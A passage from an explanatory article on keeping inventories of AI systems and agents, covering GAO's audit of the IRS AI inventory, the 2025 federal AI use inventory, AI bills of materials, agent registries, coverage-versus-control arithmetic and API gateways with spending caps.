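The IRS relied heavily on asking its staff to report AI uses, sending agency-wide requests in October 2024 and August 2025. But some officials who knew about the rules didn't realise they applied to AI bought from contractors. Such uses are also hard to find. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI in its service.

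GAO suggested searching contracts for AI-related keywords. IRS purchasing officials warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants, not the technology, so the word "AI" may not appear. An official who had tried the method still considered it feasible. The IRS also had contract software, already listed in the inventory, with an AI search function that could have helped.

Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how many systems remain hidden. Suppose billing records reveal 30 AI systems and code scans reveal 24, with 18 on both lists. The shop then knows of 36. If the searches are independent, the 18 shared systems are 75% of what the code scans found, so billing probably finds about 75% of all systems. The estimated total is

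30 / 0.75 = 40

which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a system that someone set up privately is likely to escape both searches.

### Bills of materials and agent registries

A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program. An AI bill of materials adds components such as models and datasets, with their versions and sources. OWASP's checklist recommends including AI components in these lists, and Resilient Cyber notes that CycloneDX, OWASP's format for bills of materials, supports machine learning.

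For the delivery assistant, the bill of materials would list the model, the payment package and any MCP software. If a supplier withdraws a model or announces a flaw in a package, the shop can search its bills of materials for affected applications. Software can generate much of this list from the code, but the list normally doesn't include a spending cap or shutdown method. It might also include the payment package without showing that the package can issue refunds. The inventory record therefore needs to link to the bill of materials, and someone still has to examine the tools.

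An agent registry is a live directory of agents, their identities and their permissions. A host or gateway can check the registry and refuse requests from agents that aren't listed, whereas an inventory kept in a spreadsheet can't block requests. A registry also helps when agents create other agents. In the earlier delegation example, one request led to 40 agents, and a person couldn't usefully write 40 records for a task that lasts a minute. The registry could instead hold one approved design with an owner and a maximum number of copies, and software could log each copy.

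Registration doesn't prove that an agent is safe. A registered agent with permission to delete the live database can do as much damage as an unregistered one.

### When coverage matters more than better controls

Suppose an organisation's controls prevent 95% of losses on the systems they cover, but they cover only 60% of its systems. If c is the share of systems covered and e is the share of losses prevented on them, then

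losses remaining = 1 − c × e

The remaining losses are 1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.43, or 43% of the original. The organisation could improve its controls or extend them to more systems.

| Systems covered | Losses prevented on those systems | Total losses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 43% |
| 60% | 99% | 40.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% |

Better controls barely reduce losses, because even perfect ones would leave the 40% that comes from systems they don't cover. Extending the existing controls to 90% of systems removes about two thirds of the remaining losses.

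This calculation assumes that losses are spread evenly across systems, which is unlikely. The ledger agent cost $50,000 in an hour, while a parcel question costs less than a cent. If the covered 60% of systems accounted for 90% of potential losses, the original controls would leave 14.5% of those potential losses. If they accounted for 30%, perhaps because nobody watches the others, 71.5% would remain. This is why NIST's minimum of listing high-risk systems makes sense, although an organisation can overlook a dangerous system when it decides which ones are high-risk.

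The example also assumes very good controls. If they prevented only 20% of losses on the 60% of systems they cover, 88% of total losses would remain. Extending them to 90% of systems would reduce that to 82%, while improving them to prevent 60% of losses on the original systems would reduce it to 64%. An organisation with weak controls may therefore gain more from improving them on the systems it knows about than from a long search for others.

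In either case, c counts only systems under control. If the shop discovers and records the supplier agent but sets no limits on it, the shop's expected losses stay the same.

### The US government's inventory

The US government offers an unusually public test of whether large organisations can keep such a list. A 2020 executive order first required federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI, and Congress later made this a legal duty. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the current rules. Agencies must report AI they are developing, testing or using, including AI inside other products, as well as AI they have retired since the previous inventory.

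The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, and most basic and applied research are exempt from this reporting. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or generating code, unless a use is "high-impact". The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026.

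For each separately reported use, the form may include questions about its purpose, outputs, supplier, stage of development and use of personal data. High-impact uses in operation also require answers about testing, monitoring, appeals and a fail-safe. But the form has no fields for an agent's tools, credentials or spending limit, and the closest it has to a field for an owner is an email address. It wouldn't help Shah trace a leaked key, though it can help the public see where the government uses AI.

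The consolidated federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Government Executive counts 56 agencies and Brookings counts 41, probably because some agencies submitted a return without listing individual uses.

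Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase on Brookings' baseline. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a NASA spokeswoman attributed the agency's rise to fuller reporting, not a major change in actual use. The 3,611 uses also include systems that are not in operation. About 9% of the uses had been retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were still in development or testing.

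Many entries are incomplete. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some required information about how agencies manage their risks. Some agencies also omit the identifiers that would let readers track a use from year to year.

GAO examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five had comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had included uses they later decided weren't AI.

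The most detailed example is GAO's audit of the IRS, whose list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. But 43 of the uses added in 2023 or later had begun before the first list was published. A system for identifying possible insider threats began in November 2022 and wasn't listed until June 2025. The auditors also found quality problems in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no clear status, such as whether the project was active or paused.

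The list also omitted ID.me's AI and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information. After GAO raised the ID.me case, the IRS began adding entries for it. The investigators planned to submit seven more uses. The officials responsible for the missing entries told GAO they hadn't known that the AI governance process applied to their contracted systems. Those systems had therefore gone without oversight as well as being left off the list, which is good evidence for treating an inventory as the first step.

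An inventory helps only if someone consults it. The IRS had at least six AI projects for extracting data from paper tax forms, from different suppliers and across five business units. It also had two projects that analysed the same tax form for possible audits. Staff on the newer project said that knowing about the older one sooner might have saved them time and money. Business units could check the inventory before starting a project, but IRS policy didn't require them to.

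The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory much later, in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. In a May report, GAO found that the SBA had not consistently met the reporting requirement. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September review in which the SBA's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the project high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Members of the public couldn't have questioned that judgement from the inventory, because it didn't list the project.

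When an inventory entry carries extra duties, people can also have a reason to change it. In April 2026, agencies had to bring high-impact uses into compliance with minimum risk practices or end them. FedScoop reports that several agencies revised their inventories around that time, adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have been justified, but an organisation that imposes extra work on high-risk systems should have someone other than the system's owner check the label.

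These audits show that unlisted systems can escape oversight and that a legal duty to keep an inventory doesn't guarantee a complete one. None of them measured whether an inventory reduced losses or security incidents.

### Lists go out of date

A developer can change the assistant's model or add a tool in minutes, and the record becomes wrong unless someone updates it. If a tenth of correct records become wrong each month and nobody fixes them, the share still correct after a year is

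0.9¹² = 28%

With a full review every three months, the share never falls below 0.9³, or about 73%. The shop's real rate of change could be much higher or lower, but an annual review is too slow for applications that change every few weeks.

Staff shortages make this worse. In early 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries after cuts to the AI governance team. Officials then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred partial information to none. That was reasonable under pressure. A name and a contact are enough to begin an inquiry, but not to shut down a system outside working hours.

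Wrong information can be worse than a blank field. If the record lists only the delivery assistant as using a key, but a developer has since connected the checkout page to it, Shah could disable the checkout by mistake. Software should update whatever it can read directly, such as the model version, tool list, permissions and recent spending. People need to confirm the owner, the purpose and whether the application is still needed.

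The shop can also link updates to events that already need someone's attention. It could refuse to issue a key without a record, and require an employee's agents to be reassigned when that employee leaves. If nobody confirms a record by its review date, the shop could warn the owner and deputy, then disable the key a week later. This would have caught the supplier agent, but it could also interrupt a useful service because two people ignored an email, so automatic expiry is safer for experiments than for anything customers rely on.

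### Could a gateway come first?

An organisation could skip the search and require all model calls to pass through a gateway, which can enforce a budget from the first day. The organisation would block direct connections from its network to providers and replace applications' provider keys with gateway credentials. The gateway's logs would then list the active applications without anyone filling in a form.

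This objection to putting the inventory first is strong, especially for a new company with few existing applications. Unlike a form, a gateway doesn't depend on people remembering to report what they have built. It can also give every unregistered application a small default budget, such as $20 a month, so an unknown agent can't spend $50,000 before someone discovers it.

In an older organisation, though, the gateway may miss the systems that are hardest to find. Calls never pass through the organisation's network if a supplier such as ID.me runs AI on its own servers, or if an employee uses a private account on a home computer. The attacker who used the Brazilian tyre shop's old Maps key called Google directly, so a gateway at the shop would have recorded none of the 594,000 calls.

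An inventory could easily have missed that key too, because nobody had reason to list a map key as an AI credential. To catch it, the shop would have needed to check all the project's existing keys when it enabled Gemini, which is another reason to tie inventory updates to events such as enabling a service.

A gateway's log also lacks information that only people can supply. It can show that a credential made 15,000 calls in an hour, but not whether that is normal for the task, who may stop it or what else would fail if they did. The organisation can build the inventory and the gateway together by requiring an owner and a purpose before it issues a gateway credential.

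Limits can also reach systems that nobody has listed, because a hard cap on a provider account covers every application that uses the account, including forgotten ones. The online shop could set its $500 cap in minutes and begin the inventory the same afternoon. But the shop cannot cap an account that an employee opened with a company card until someone finds the charge on the card statement.
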